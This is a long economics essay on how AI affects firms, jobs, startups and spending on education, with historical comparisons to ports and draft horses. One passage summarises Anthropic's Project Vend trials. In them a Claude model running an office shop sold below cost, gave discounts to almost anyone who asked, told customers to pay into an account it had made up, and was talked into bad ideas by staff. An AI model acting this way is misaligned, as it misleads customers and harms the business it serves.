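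*All Aboard*, by Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues, looks at port cities around the world and finds a less favourable result. A better port attracts people by giving a city easier access to trade, but a modern port also takes up valuable land and has other local drawbacks, and these cancelled out the gain in population. Location may help explain why the two studies differ, since a port that spreads over cheap land outside a city displaces less than one that spreads through the middle of it.

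New York, San Francisco and London remained major cities without their central docks. They had offices, universities, shops and theatres that did not depend on the docks, so they could survive the loss of one of their oldest industries, much as AT&T survived the loss of its largest occupation. But the dockside neighbourhoods lost their work, sometimes for decades, and many of the people who had depended on it never got comparable jobs.

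In all of these cases, people still did most of the remaining work and had to live near it. Employers and workers each went to Richmond because the other was there. Machines that need only power, cooling and a data connection would remove employers' reason to locate near workers. People might still stay in cities for a long time, because they also choose them for their friends, families, schools and entertainment. The history of cities is therefore better evidence that people would keep living in them than that firms would keep producing there.

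## Whether firms now fill old roles with AI or reorganise around it

The share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Larger companies have gone further. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on profits before interest and tax stayed at 37 percent.

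Such surveys count a firm as an AI user whether it gives its clerks a chatbot or uses AI instead of employing clerks. *AI is the Strategy* (2025) describes one company at each end of this range. At Shopify, a large Canadian e-commerce company, chief executive Tobi Lütke told staff to ask whether AI could do a job before opening a new position. Under this policy, staff consider AI for existing kinds of roles one at a time. The three founders of Swan AI, a startup, instead aimed to reach $30 million in annual recurring revenue without hiring anyone, by running more than twenty AI agents. Because this was a target, it is evidence only of what some founders want to build.

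### Little change in pay or hours

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked large Danish surveys of chatbot use to official records of pay and hours. Most employers in the occupations best suited to chatbots had encouraged or introduced them, and workers said they were more productive. But two years after ChatGPT's launch, neither earnings nor recorded hours had measurably changed. The estimates rule out effects larger than 2 percent for individual workers or whole workplaces.

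The work itself did change, as employers added tasks such as generating content, overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems. Some workers who adopted chatbots moved into better-paid occupations where the tools were more useful, but too few did to affect average pay.

The gains were small, which helps explain why pay stayed the same. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saved at 3 percent, or just over an hour in a 37-hour week. According to Imas and colleagues, only 3 to 7 percent of the value of that time reached workers as higher pay. Even at the top of this range, pay would rise by about 0.2 percent, too little for the study to detect. The data come from before firms widely adopted agents, so they are better evidence about chatbots than about today's systems.

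### A company that doubled its code changes

Programmers have used agents more than most workers, and one software company's records show how this affected the roles around them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, and chose to measure it by pull requests, which are batches of code changes submitted for colleagues to check before they become part of the product.

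The company reached the target in the tenth month.

| | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests a month per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that the company labelled as AI's work | Near zero | About 90% |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that AI tools reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |
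| Monthly spending on Claude Code, the main AI tool, per developer | $42 (July 2025) | $856 |

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and allowed for other influences by using co-workers whose habits had not changed as a comparison group. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46 percent at the level of use in April 2026, so they attribute only part of the doubling to it. Output rose by only about 12 percent when a developer first adopted the tools, then kept growing with use. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. Overwork may matter more at other companies. Scientific American reports on a study of over 500 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 27.2 percent and code submitted outside normal hours rose by 19.6 percent.

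The reviewers couldn't keep up, because pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company responded mainly by giving reviewing to AI as well. People still commented on roughly 1.7 times as many pull requests as before, because the total had grown so much, but they approved many more without comment.

This company mostly filled old roles with AI. It kept the process in which one party writes code, another checks it and the change then goes into the product, but used machines as both writer and checker. Some human roles changed slightly. Managers, many of whom had written little code, raised their output by about 86 percent when they adopted AI.

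Adoption raised output by 44 percent in code collections started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12 percent in older ones. Similarly, factory owners who electrified found new buildings easier to arrange around motors than old ones. But the newer code collections also used more modern programming languages, so age may not be the only reason for the difference.

If a developer costs the company $15,000 a month, Claude Code accounted for about 5 percent of its combined spending on developers and the tool. By Hanson's measure, which is based on pay, people would therefore still be doing almost all of this work, even though AI wrote nine-tenths of the pull requests.

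The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that quality held up. This measure would not reveal code that works now but is hard to maintain. He and colleagues also consider the company an unusually favourable setting because it did not limit spending on AI tools, and they treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

### Why more code has not produced as much more software

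A pull request is several steps away from a product that someone uses. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured each step for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types, to agents that complete tasks on their own. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all of them.

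| Stage of production | Output as a multiple of what it would have been |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to weak links in the process. AI speeds up the writing of code, but people still have to review the changes, combine them and decide when a version is ready. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage, so extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. With this elasticity, Jones and Tonetti's formula for the whole economy implies that making half of all work infinitely productive would raise output by only 26 percent. The comparison is rough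 because the model of software production has several stages in a row, but it shows how a large increase in code can lead to only a modest increase in finished software.

Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with earlier tools. They estimated that AI wrote 29 percent of Python functions (small units of a program) in the United States, and that this had raised quarterly code output by 3.6 percent.

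One would expect this gap if firms gave one role to a machine and left the neighbouring roles unchanged, because the finished work would then wait for the next person. The gap could also arise because AI writes longer code for the same result, which would inflate the number of lines, or because developers use AI for projects that were never worth finishing by hand.

Customers are another bottleneck, and one that a firm can't remove by reorganising itself. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces, including those of Apple and Google. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any. A growing share of new apps never attracts even a modest number of users. The data can't show whether this is because many of the extra apps are poor or because people take time to discover them. The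 study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

Many firms may not know what to change. *Mapping AI into Production* reports an experiment in which researchers told some of 515 fast-growing startups how other firms had reorganised production around AI. Those startups then found 44 percent more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes what usually happens instead: a company hands out AI tools and some employees work faster, but the company's overall performance barely changes.

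### How startups built around AI differ

New firms have no old roles to fill, so they better show what people would build if they started with AI. *AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) compared American startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. The AI-native firms were 25 percent smaller. Their shares of managers and of entry-level workers were each about 15 percent lower, their share of engineers was 13 percent higher, and their hierarchies were half a level shallower. Investors still valued them about as highly as the larger firms.

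Much of the evidence comes from Y Combinator, a Californian programme that funds and advises new companies. According to a summary by Antoine Buteau, the sample included 2,891 startups that took part between 2020 and 2024, of which 990 described themselves as AI companies. Kim and Koning checked the pattern in a second group of venture-backed American startups, using software to classify each firm from its description. They observed the workforces in January 2025, before the most capable agents existed.

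The size of a firm's workforce was related more to what it sold than to which tools its staff used. HRD's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that firms with AI built into their products had about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. AI startups were also 2.6 times as likely to mention tools such as ChatGPT in job advertisements, but mentioning them did not predict a smaller workforce once the researchers allowed for other differences.

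Gamma, which sells software for making presentations, shows why. A design agency that gives its designers AI tools still has to discuss each presentation, draft it and revise it with the client. Gamma's customers type a request and revise the result themselves, so about 30 employees can serve millions of users. This is clearly reorganisation, because the customer and the software now share the designer's role without an agency. Reorganisation seems to go furthest in services, where AI-native firms were about 70 percent smaller than their peers.

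The 25 percent figure is hard to interpret because founders choose whether to build around AI, and those who do may differ from other founders in ways that would have kept their firms small anyway. They more often hire people who are senior, male, based in Silicon Valley and from elite universities, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*. A small group of experienced engineers might need few managers with or without AI. Some startups may also call themselves AI companies to attract investors, and a high valuation reflects investors' hopes rather than the firm's output. A fairer test would be to follow these firms until they are ten years old and see whether they add managers as they grow.

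Smaller firms don't necessarily mean fewer jobs, because there may be more firms. Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, found that startup formation rose by 20 percent and employment in very young firms by 7 percent in American industries whose tasks people often give to AI, relative to other industries. Many of the new firms were outside the usual centres of venture capital, and they hired people in the occupations most exposed to AI.

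These results are not fully consistent. Bena and colleagues also estimate that new startups in exposed industries have 25 percent fewer employees. If there were 20 percent more firms and each was 25 percent smaller, total employment would fall by 10 percent rather than rise. The figures probably describe different groups of firms. The fall in size seems to come from a database of startups that investors follow, while the rise in employment comes from government records of all young firms, including many unlike software startups.

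Bena and colleagues note that existing startups exposed to AI cut their workforces by about 3 percent, and UNC Kenan-Flagler reports that jobs at new startups broadly made up for these losses. Workers were therefore moving from older startups to newer, smaller ones, which is a mild form of the change that would matter most for the survival of firms.

### Radiologists and programmers

Radiologists have kept their role in the ten years since Geoffrey Hinton's forecast. Hospitals added AI to help read scans but did not change the rest of the job or the rules about who may sign a report.

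Programmers need no licence and their employers can change the job freely, so it has changed much more. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers went from writing almost all of the code to directing and checking AI that wrote it. Yet the company did not need fewer developers. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold and pull requests per developer about 2.1-fold, which implies that the number of people submitting code grew by about half, though some of these people were managers.

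Teams may be getting smaller. Imas and colleagues cite research in which developers with AI worked in smaller groups, and an experiment in which one person with AI matched the quality of a two-person team without it. They also cite studies in which firms that adopted AI moved staff out of routine roles without shrinking overall. Both professions have so far kept their names and members, but only in radiology are most of the tasks still the same.

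### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The strongest sign of job losses is among people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. They found no such gap among experienced workers.

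The 19 percent is a gap between two groups, not a fall in the number of jobs. If employment in the less exposed group had grown by 10 percent, employment in the exposed group would have fallen by about 11 percent (1.10 × 0.81 ≈ 0.89). If the less exposed group had grown by 25 percent, the exposed group would have grown slightly too.

Economists disagree about the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates when the first version of the study appeared. Rates rose sharply in 2022 and 2023, just as ChatGPT arrived. Expensive borrowing could produce a similar pattern if it affected software and other AI-exposed industries most, because when a firm stops hiring, its number of young workers falls first.

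Two findings suggest that interest rates are not the whole explanation. In August 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of 13 percent after controlling for anything that affected a whole firm at once, such as higher borrowing costs. The gap has also widened steadily since then, long after the sharp rise in rates. Neither finding proves that AI was the cause, because a firm under financial pressure might cut its junior programmers and keep its junior receptionists for reasons unrelated to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no significant effect on pay or hours in any Danish occupation, although their data end earlier and come from a different labour market.

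If AI is responsible for the decline in junior employment, the decline fits firms that fill old roles with AI better than firms that reorganise around it. Imas and colleagues attribute the decline to reduced hiring, so firms are apparently leaving entry-level positions empty while senior colleagues keep the same jobs. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, shows that employment stayed stable or grew among older customer service representatives but fell among the youngest.

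### What happened when AI ran a shop

A firm with no human staff would be the most complete form of reorganisation, but the public trials so far have been tiny. In *Project Vend: Can Claude run a small shop?* (June 2025), Anthropic described letting one of its Claude models run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs, an AI testing company, filled the shelves.

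The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked and, for a time, told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It failed at things a shopkeeper does without much thought, such as remembering last week's mistake and refusing a bad deal.

Anthropic reported a second trial in December 2025. It used newer models, gave them better tools for tracking stock and customers, and added a second AI as the shopkeeper's manager. The business mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited the tools and fixed procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, more than the AI manager, which was often as generous as the shopkeeper. Staff could still talk the shopkeeper into bad ideas, and people still handled the goods and stepped in when something went wrong.

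Imas and colleagues similarly conclude from these trials and a simulated one that AI-run shops get worse over long periods unless people add a lot of supporting software and rules. The models are now old, so the trials are poor evidence of what AI could manage today. Their design is more interesting, because when Anthropic wanted to improve an AI business, it copied a human one, with a manager above a shopkeeper and a checklist for each sale. Humans still owned the business, supplied it and carried the boxes.

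### Whether displacement is within firms or between them

Most of the direct evidence is for displacement within firms, where the human share falls while the firm continues operating. The gap among young workers remained after Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for changes that affected whole firms. Danish workplaces kept their staff and changed the tasks. The software company in He and colleagues' study automated writing and then reviewing.

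But some of these studies could hardly have found displacement between firms. A study of one surviving company can't show companies closing. SIEPR's chart of customer service workers covers only firms that stayed with the payroll company for five years, so it leaves out any that failed or started up during that time. The lack of evidence for displacement between firms is therefore a weaker reason to doubt it than it seems.

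Online freelancing is the clearest exception. Each freelancer is in effect a one-person firm, and customers can switch to a chatbot without firing anyone. Imas and colleagues cite studies in which the number of jobs and freelancers' earnings fell after AI arrived, while the remaining jobs became more complex. They interpret this as displacement between firms, which their model predicts will happen where workers gain least from coordinating with colleagues. Startups are a more doubtful case because, although they are leaner and more numerous, nobody has shown that they are taking enough customers from established firms to put those firms out of business.

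A statistical office could settle the matter with figures that firms already have. Let h be the share of a firm's spending on work that goes to people, with the rest going to AI, and let s be the firm's share of all such spending in its industry. The human share of the industry is then the sum of s × h over all firms, and any change in it has two parts:

change in human share = Σ (average s × change in h) + Σ (average h × change in s)

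Each average is the mean of a firm's values at the start and end of the period. The first sum is displacement within firms, and the second is displacement between them. Suppose an established firm accounts for 90 percent of an industry's spending on work and an AI-native rival accounts for the other 10 percent. The established firm pays 95 percent of its spending on work to people, and the rival pays 40 percent. Some years later, the established firm accounts for 80 percent of the industry's spending and pays 85 percent of its own spending to people, while the rival accounts for 20 percent and pays 30 percent to people. The human share of the industry's spending has fallen by 15.5 points, from 89.5 to 74 percent. Changes within the two firms account for 10 of those points, and the shift of business from the established firm to its rival accounts for the other 5.5.

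Payroll records omit what firms spend on AI. Imas and colleagues recommend recording both payroll and AI spending for each firm, along with changes in the mix of firms in each market. The records should also include AI used in services that firms buy. FazeShift, a ten-person startup that Kim and Koning describe, sells automated invoicing and debt collection. A customer that closes its own invoicing department and pays FazeShift instead has moved the work outside the firm, but its accounts would show only a smaller payroll and a larger bill from a supplier.

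## What would replace the industries that raise and train people

Even in the mildest of Hanson's scenarios, industries that design, build and maintain machines replace those that raise and train people. He doesn't estimate the size of either group.

### How much Americans spend on raising and educating people

*Establishing a Practical, Return-on-Investment Framework for Education and Skills Development* (Lips, Barry and Mathavan) estimates that the United States spends $1.6 trillion a year on schools, colleges and universities, or 7 percent of national output. This leaves out the time students could have spent earning money and the time parents spend helping them. *An Accounting Framework for Human Capital* (Mallatt, 2026) includes both, for a total of about $2.6 trillion in 2023. It values students' time at what similar young people earn, and parents' time at the hourly wage of an elementary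 school teacher.

Her total covers only formal education. It omits training at work, for which detailed data are lacking, and it includes the time a parent spends helping with homework but not the time spent feeding a baby. A parent who spends ten hours a week on such uncounted care for 18 years gives 9,360 hours, worth about $187,000 at an assumed $20 an hour.

The economist John Kendrick used a much broader definition. He counted what families spend on children until they reach working age, along with education, job training, half of all medical spending, and the costs of finding a job or moving for one. He too left out parents' time. In *Summary and Research Agenda* (1976), he found that total investment in people, buildings, machines and research rose from about 43 percent of US output in 1929 to almost half in 1969, on an enlarged measure of output. Over that period, the share spent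 on rearing children fell, while the share spent on education and training rose by 80 percent.

### What education is worth in earnings

Jorgenson and Fraumeni developed a different method, which values education by the earnings it adds. It starts with the oldest workers and goes backwards one year at a time:

V(a) = earnings at age a + s × (1 + g)/(1 + r) × V(a + 1)

V(a) is what a person of age a can expect to earn over the rest of their life. The chance of surviving another year is s, wages grow at the rate g, and the discount rate r makes later earnings count for less. The value of a year of school is how much it raises V. Mallatt sets g at 2 percent and r at 4 percent.

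In 2019, Americans with some college or a two-year degree earned about $6,400 a year more than those who stopped at high school. If a two-year course caused all of that difference and the difference lasted for a 40-year career, the course would be worth about $176,000, ignoring the small chance of dying before retirement. By Mallatt's figures, it would cost about $73,000, made up of $25,000 a year in lost wages and $11,600 a year in fees and living costs.

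She values the education the whole country received in 2023 at nearly $6 trillion, about as much as Americans invested that year in buildings, equipment, software and all other non-human capital. Jorgenson and Fraumeni's own estimates are higher, with investment in people at least four times investment in everything else, and human capital worth over eleven times as much as physical capital. Their figures are so large partly because they count every birth as an investment and value unpaid time as well as paid work.

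These valuations depend heavily on the discount rate. Raising it from 4 to 10 percent cuts Mallatt's estimate for 1995 by almost half, and Abraham and Mallatt show that different assumptions can close the gap between the cost of education and its value in earnings. The cost figures are therefore the safer measure of the industry's size.

### What companies spend on machines

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. Much of the money goes to AI data centres and their chips. The $725 billion is a little over a quarter of what Mallatt estimates Americans put into education in 2023, although the companies also build in other countries and not all of the spending is for AI.

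Spending on buildings and equipment is a closer comparison. American governments invested $183 billion in long-lived assets for education in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Government gross investment* series. The four companies plan to invest about four times as much. Most of the cost of education is people's time, whereas most of the cost of machine workers seems to be equipment.

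Chip makers receive a large part of this money. Nvidia, the leading supplier, took in $89 billion from data centres in the three months to late July 2026, as Fortune reported in August. Much of that came from the four companies' spending, so the two figures can't be added together. Electricity costs less. Epoch AI ranks Colossus 2, at about 946 megawatts, as the largest AI data centre in operation. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running it at full power for a year would cost about $660 million.

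So far, education has kept growing along with the machine industries. After adjusting for inflation, the cost of American education doubled between 1994 and 2023.

### The cost of one more worker

Thirteen years of school at $15,600 a year, the average for 2022, cost about $203,000. A two-year course brings the cost of raising and training one person to about $276,000, not counting food, housing and parental care. That is $6,900 a year over a 40-year career, without interest, and training a second worker in the same skills costs the same amount again.

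A machine worker costs F/N + h, where F is the cost of developing the model, N is the number of copies at work, and h is the cost of running one copy. AI companies rarely publish F, so the table uses $10 billion as an illustration and $725 billion as an extreme case. The second figure is all the capital spending that the four companies planned for 2026, treated as if it went into one model. The table assumes that each model lasts one year before a better one replaces it, and that each copy does one person's work.

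| Copies at work | Development cost per copy if F is $10 billion | Development cost per copy if F is $725 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $7.25 million |
| 1 million | $10,000 | $725,000 |
| 10 million | $1,000 | $72,500 |
| 100 million | $100 | $7,250 |
| 1 billion | $10 | $725 |

The $10 billion model becomes cheaper to prepare than a person at about 1.4 million copies, and the $725 billion model at about 105 million. A machine that could do only one small trade would be unlikely to reach either number. With 50,000 copies, the $10 billion model would cost $200,000 a year per copy, so training people would still be cheaper. Developers avoid this problem by selling one general model to many trades.

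The running cost, h, doesn't fall as the number of copies rises. He and colleagues' software company spent $856 a month per developer on Claude Code, or about $10,300 a year, which is a rough guide to h. That money paid for help with a programmer's job rather than a replacement, so a complete machine worker might cost considerably more. The $856 is also a price, so it may already include part of F.

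Training a machine is a fixed cost, so a supplier's cost per copy falls as it puts more copies to work. If training costs $10 billion (F) and each copy costs another $10,300 (h), a supplier with ten million copies at work has a total cost of $11,300 per copy. A rival with one million has a cost of $20,300 and would have to charge 80 percent more to break even. Perhaps only a few suppliers will sell enough copies to recover the cost of training. Large and small schools can exist side by side more easily, because teaching twice as many students costs roughly twice as much.

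But the advantage of size eventually fades. A supplier with 100 million copies has a cost of $10,400 per copy, only 8 percent less than one with ten million. A large market could therefore support several suppliers. Some developers also publish their models for anyone to run, so other firms can offer machine workers without paying F.

Parents, students and taxpayers usually pay R, rather than employers, and they have already spent the money by the time a person applies for a job. An employer compares the person's wage with the price of the machine. Trained people may therefore go on working for lower pay long after training their successors has stopped being worthwhile. American farmers went through a similar change with draft horses.

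### How tractors replaced draft horses

Before tractors, American farms produced most of their own power. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, estimate that a mature farm horse ate the crop from about three acres a year, and that draft animals on farms consumed the output of 22 percent of all harvested cropland. The animals also needed stables, harnesses, shoes and daily care. Breeding was a separate trade. In 1920, 73 percent of farms had horses but only 1.5 percent had a stallion, so most owners paid for a stallion's services, and about half the states regulated the business.

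| | Near the peak | 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses and mules on farms | 26.7 million (1918) | Under 3 million |
| Cropland used to feed horses and mules | 93 million acres (1915) | 5 million acres |
| Farm power from tractors | 11 percent (1920) | 97 percent |

Farmers turned most of the land that had fed horses over to food, fibre and cattle. They bought machines and fuel instead of feeding and breeding horses. In 1955 they spent $2.2 billion on tractors, half of it on fuel and lubricants, a third on the machines themselves, and the rest on repairs. Between 1944 and 1960, the time farmers spent caring for horses fell by about 680 million hours a year, while the time spent maintaining tractors and related equipment rose by only about 100 million.

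Farm power also came from fewer suppliers as tractors replaced horses and mules. Farmers in every state had bred the animals. In 1921, 186 firms were making tractors, but by 1929 eight farm equipment manufacturers had 96 percent of the market for wheeled tractors, and International Harvester alone had 60 percent. Nearly all the successful makers had sold farm equipment before, and they learned to build engines more easily than car companies learned what farmers needed.

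Breeding declined long before the horses disappeared. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one, and call the ratio "Dobbin's q" after a similar measure in finance. When it falls below 1, breeders lose money. A lasting 10 percent drop in the ratio reduced the number of foals, relative to the number of horses, by about 7 to 9 percent. By the mid-1920s, most of the six leading breeding states in their data had less than a third as many registered breeding males as a decade earlier. Horses by then usually made up only 15 to 30 percent of the new power farmers acquired, yet animals still supplied 60 percent of all farm power in 1930. As fewer young horses replaced old ones, the average age of draft animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12.5 in 1935.

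Falling prices kept existing horses in work. After inflation, a grown horse cost less than half as much in 1925 as in 1915, and tractors made feed cheaper by freeing land. Low horse prices helped delay the adoption of tractors in the South, where horses displaced from northern farms and cities had pushed prices down. Workers could delay the adoption of machines in the same way by accepting lower pay, but only until their pay fell to what they could earn elsewhere.

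Farming survived as an industry when tractors replaced horses, but many individual farms did not. A tractor could work more land than a team of horses, so many owners bought or rented extra fields. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that without tractors, there would have been at least 956,000 more farms in 1960, and the average farm would have had 239 acres instead of 297.

### What people would still want from schools and families

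Americans still owned about 5.3 million horses in 1999, almost all for recreation, a fifth of the number on farms in 1918. The horse trades had shrunk to what people wanted for reasons other than work. The same reasoning applies to the industries that raise and train people, but far more of their purpose has nothing to do with work. Breeders sell their horses and can stop breeding when the price falls, but parents can't sell their children's future wages, and most would want children even if those children never earned any.

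Kendrick acknowledged that spending on people brings "psychic satisfactions" as well as income, but these are hard to value. Christian estimates that about half of education's value in 2009 came from time outside paid work. But his method values an hour of that time at the wage the person could have earned. If machines drove wages down, the measured value of that hour would fall too, even if the person enjoyed it just as much. We therefore can't use the estimate to predict how much education people would want in a world without jobs.

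Some parts of education would lose more demand than others if machines did the work. *Net Investment and Stocks of Human Capital in the United States, 1975-2013* (Christian, 2016) finds that 60 to 67 percent of education's value in market earnings comes from the schooling of people aged 15 and over. Vocational courses, professional schools and employers' own training exist mainly to prepare people for jobs, so they would lose most of their customers. Primary schools teach children to read, count and get along with each other, which they would still need to do. Parents use childcare partly so that they can go to work, so those without jobs might need less of it.

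The economist Becker describes a model with two stable outcomes. In one, people have many children and almost no human capital, and in the other, they have few children and educate them well. Raising children takes a lot of time, and parents who could earn high wages give up more income to do it. If machines lowered both wages and the reward for education, parents could respond in a way that has no parallel among horses, by having more children and spending less on schooling each of them. Child-rearing would then grow while education shrank. Applying the model this way is speculative, because it describes the development of human economies.

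Public funding may matter more than what families want, because governments pay for most schooling. In 2013, according to Christian, American governments spent $740 billion on education and households spent $268 billion. If governments came to depend on machines for revenue, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, they would have less financial reason to keep funding schools. Continued funding would then depend on pressure from voters who valued schools for their own sake.

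### Whether investment in people is already falling

Kulveit and colleagues predict "anticipatory disinvestment," in which firms and individuals stop investing in a skill once they expect machines to acquire it. Fewer people then learn the skill, which makes machines more necessary and speeds up the shift to them. Kulveit and colleagues give an argument for this but no data.

The two-year course costs about $73,000 and raises pay by $6,400 a year. At Mallatt's growth and discount rates, a student needs about 13 years to recover the cost. A student who expected machines to eliminate the extra pay within ten years would expect to lose money by enrolling, even if no machine could yet do the work.

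But studying costs less when jobs are scarce, because more than two-thirds of the $73,000 is lost wages. If a young person couldn't find a job anyway, the course would cost only $23,200 and pay for itself in about four years. This may be why more Americans went to college during the Great Recession. If AI makes it harder for young people to find work, enrolment could rise at first, so a rise would not prove that people expected their skills to stay valuable.

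American college enrolment rates fell between 2010 and 2023, but most of that period came before ChatGPT, and there are other explanations. The cost per student rose by about 2 percent a year after inflation, while the lifetime earnings each student gained rose by only 0.3 percent. Mallatt estimates that the annual return on education fell from 19 percent in 1997 to 15 percent in 2021. During the pandemic, community colleges also offered fewer courses in assembly, repair and maintenance, which accounts for part of the fall in enrolment among men.

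A human equivalent of Dobbin's q would be the value of education in earnings divided by its cost. By Mallatt's figures, it fell from about 3.7 in 1995 to 2.3 in 2023, though education still looked like a good investment. This ratio would be slow to reflect a threat from AI, because it assumes that today's 20-year-olds will earn at 50 what 50-year-olds with the same education earn now, plus normal wage growth. Even if everyone expected machines to take over in 2040, the ratio would not change until wages did.

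Evidence on employers is more recent but indirect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers now hire relatively fewer young people for the jobs most exposed to AI, and junior jobs are where many people learn a trade. This differs somewhat from what Kulveit and colleagues predict, because AI may already be able to do the junior tasks, but the effect on skills could be the same. A law firm that gives its document searches to AI and stops hiring trainees saves money now, but it also stops producing the experienced lawyers it will need in ten years, when AI may still be unable to do their work. Each firm can hope to hire lawyers that other firms have trained, so none has much reason to bear the cost alone.

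A direct test of the prediction would compare the hours and money firms spend training each junior employee before and after they adopt AI. The average age of workers in a profession would be easier to track, and it should rise when few newcomers enter, as it did among draft horses. A rising average age would fit the prediction much better in jobs that AI still does badly than in jobs it already does well.

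Scarcity could also interrupt the cycle. If too few people train as electricians and machines turn out not to be ready, electricians' pay will rise and attract more students. Horse breeding recovered slightly in the 1930s, when the price of horses rose relative to the cost of rearing them. Breeders could correct a mistake fairly quickly because a horse could start work at about three. Shortages of people would take longer to correct. If hospitals had stopped training radiologists after Hinton's forecast, they would be short of them today and would need many years to train more. If families had fewer children because they expected no work for them, raising the missing workers would take about two decades.
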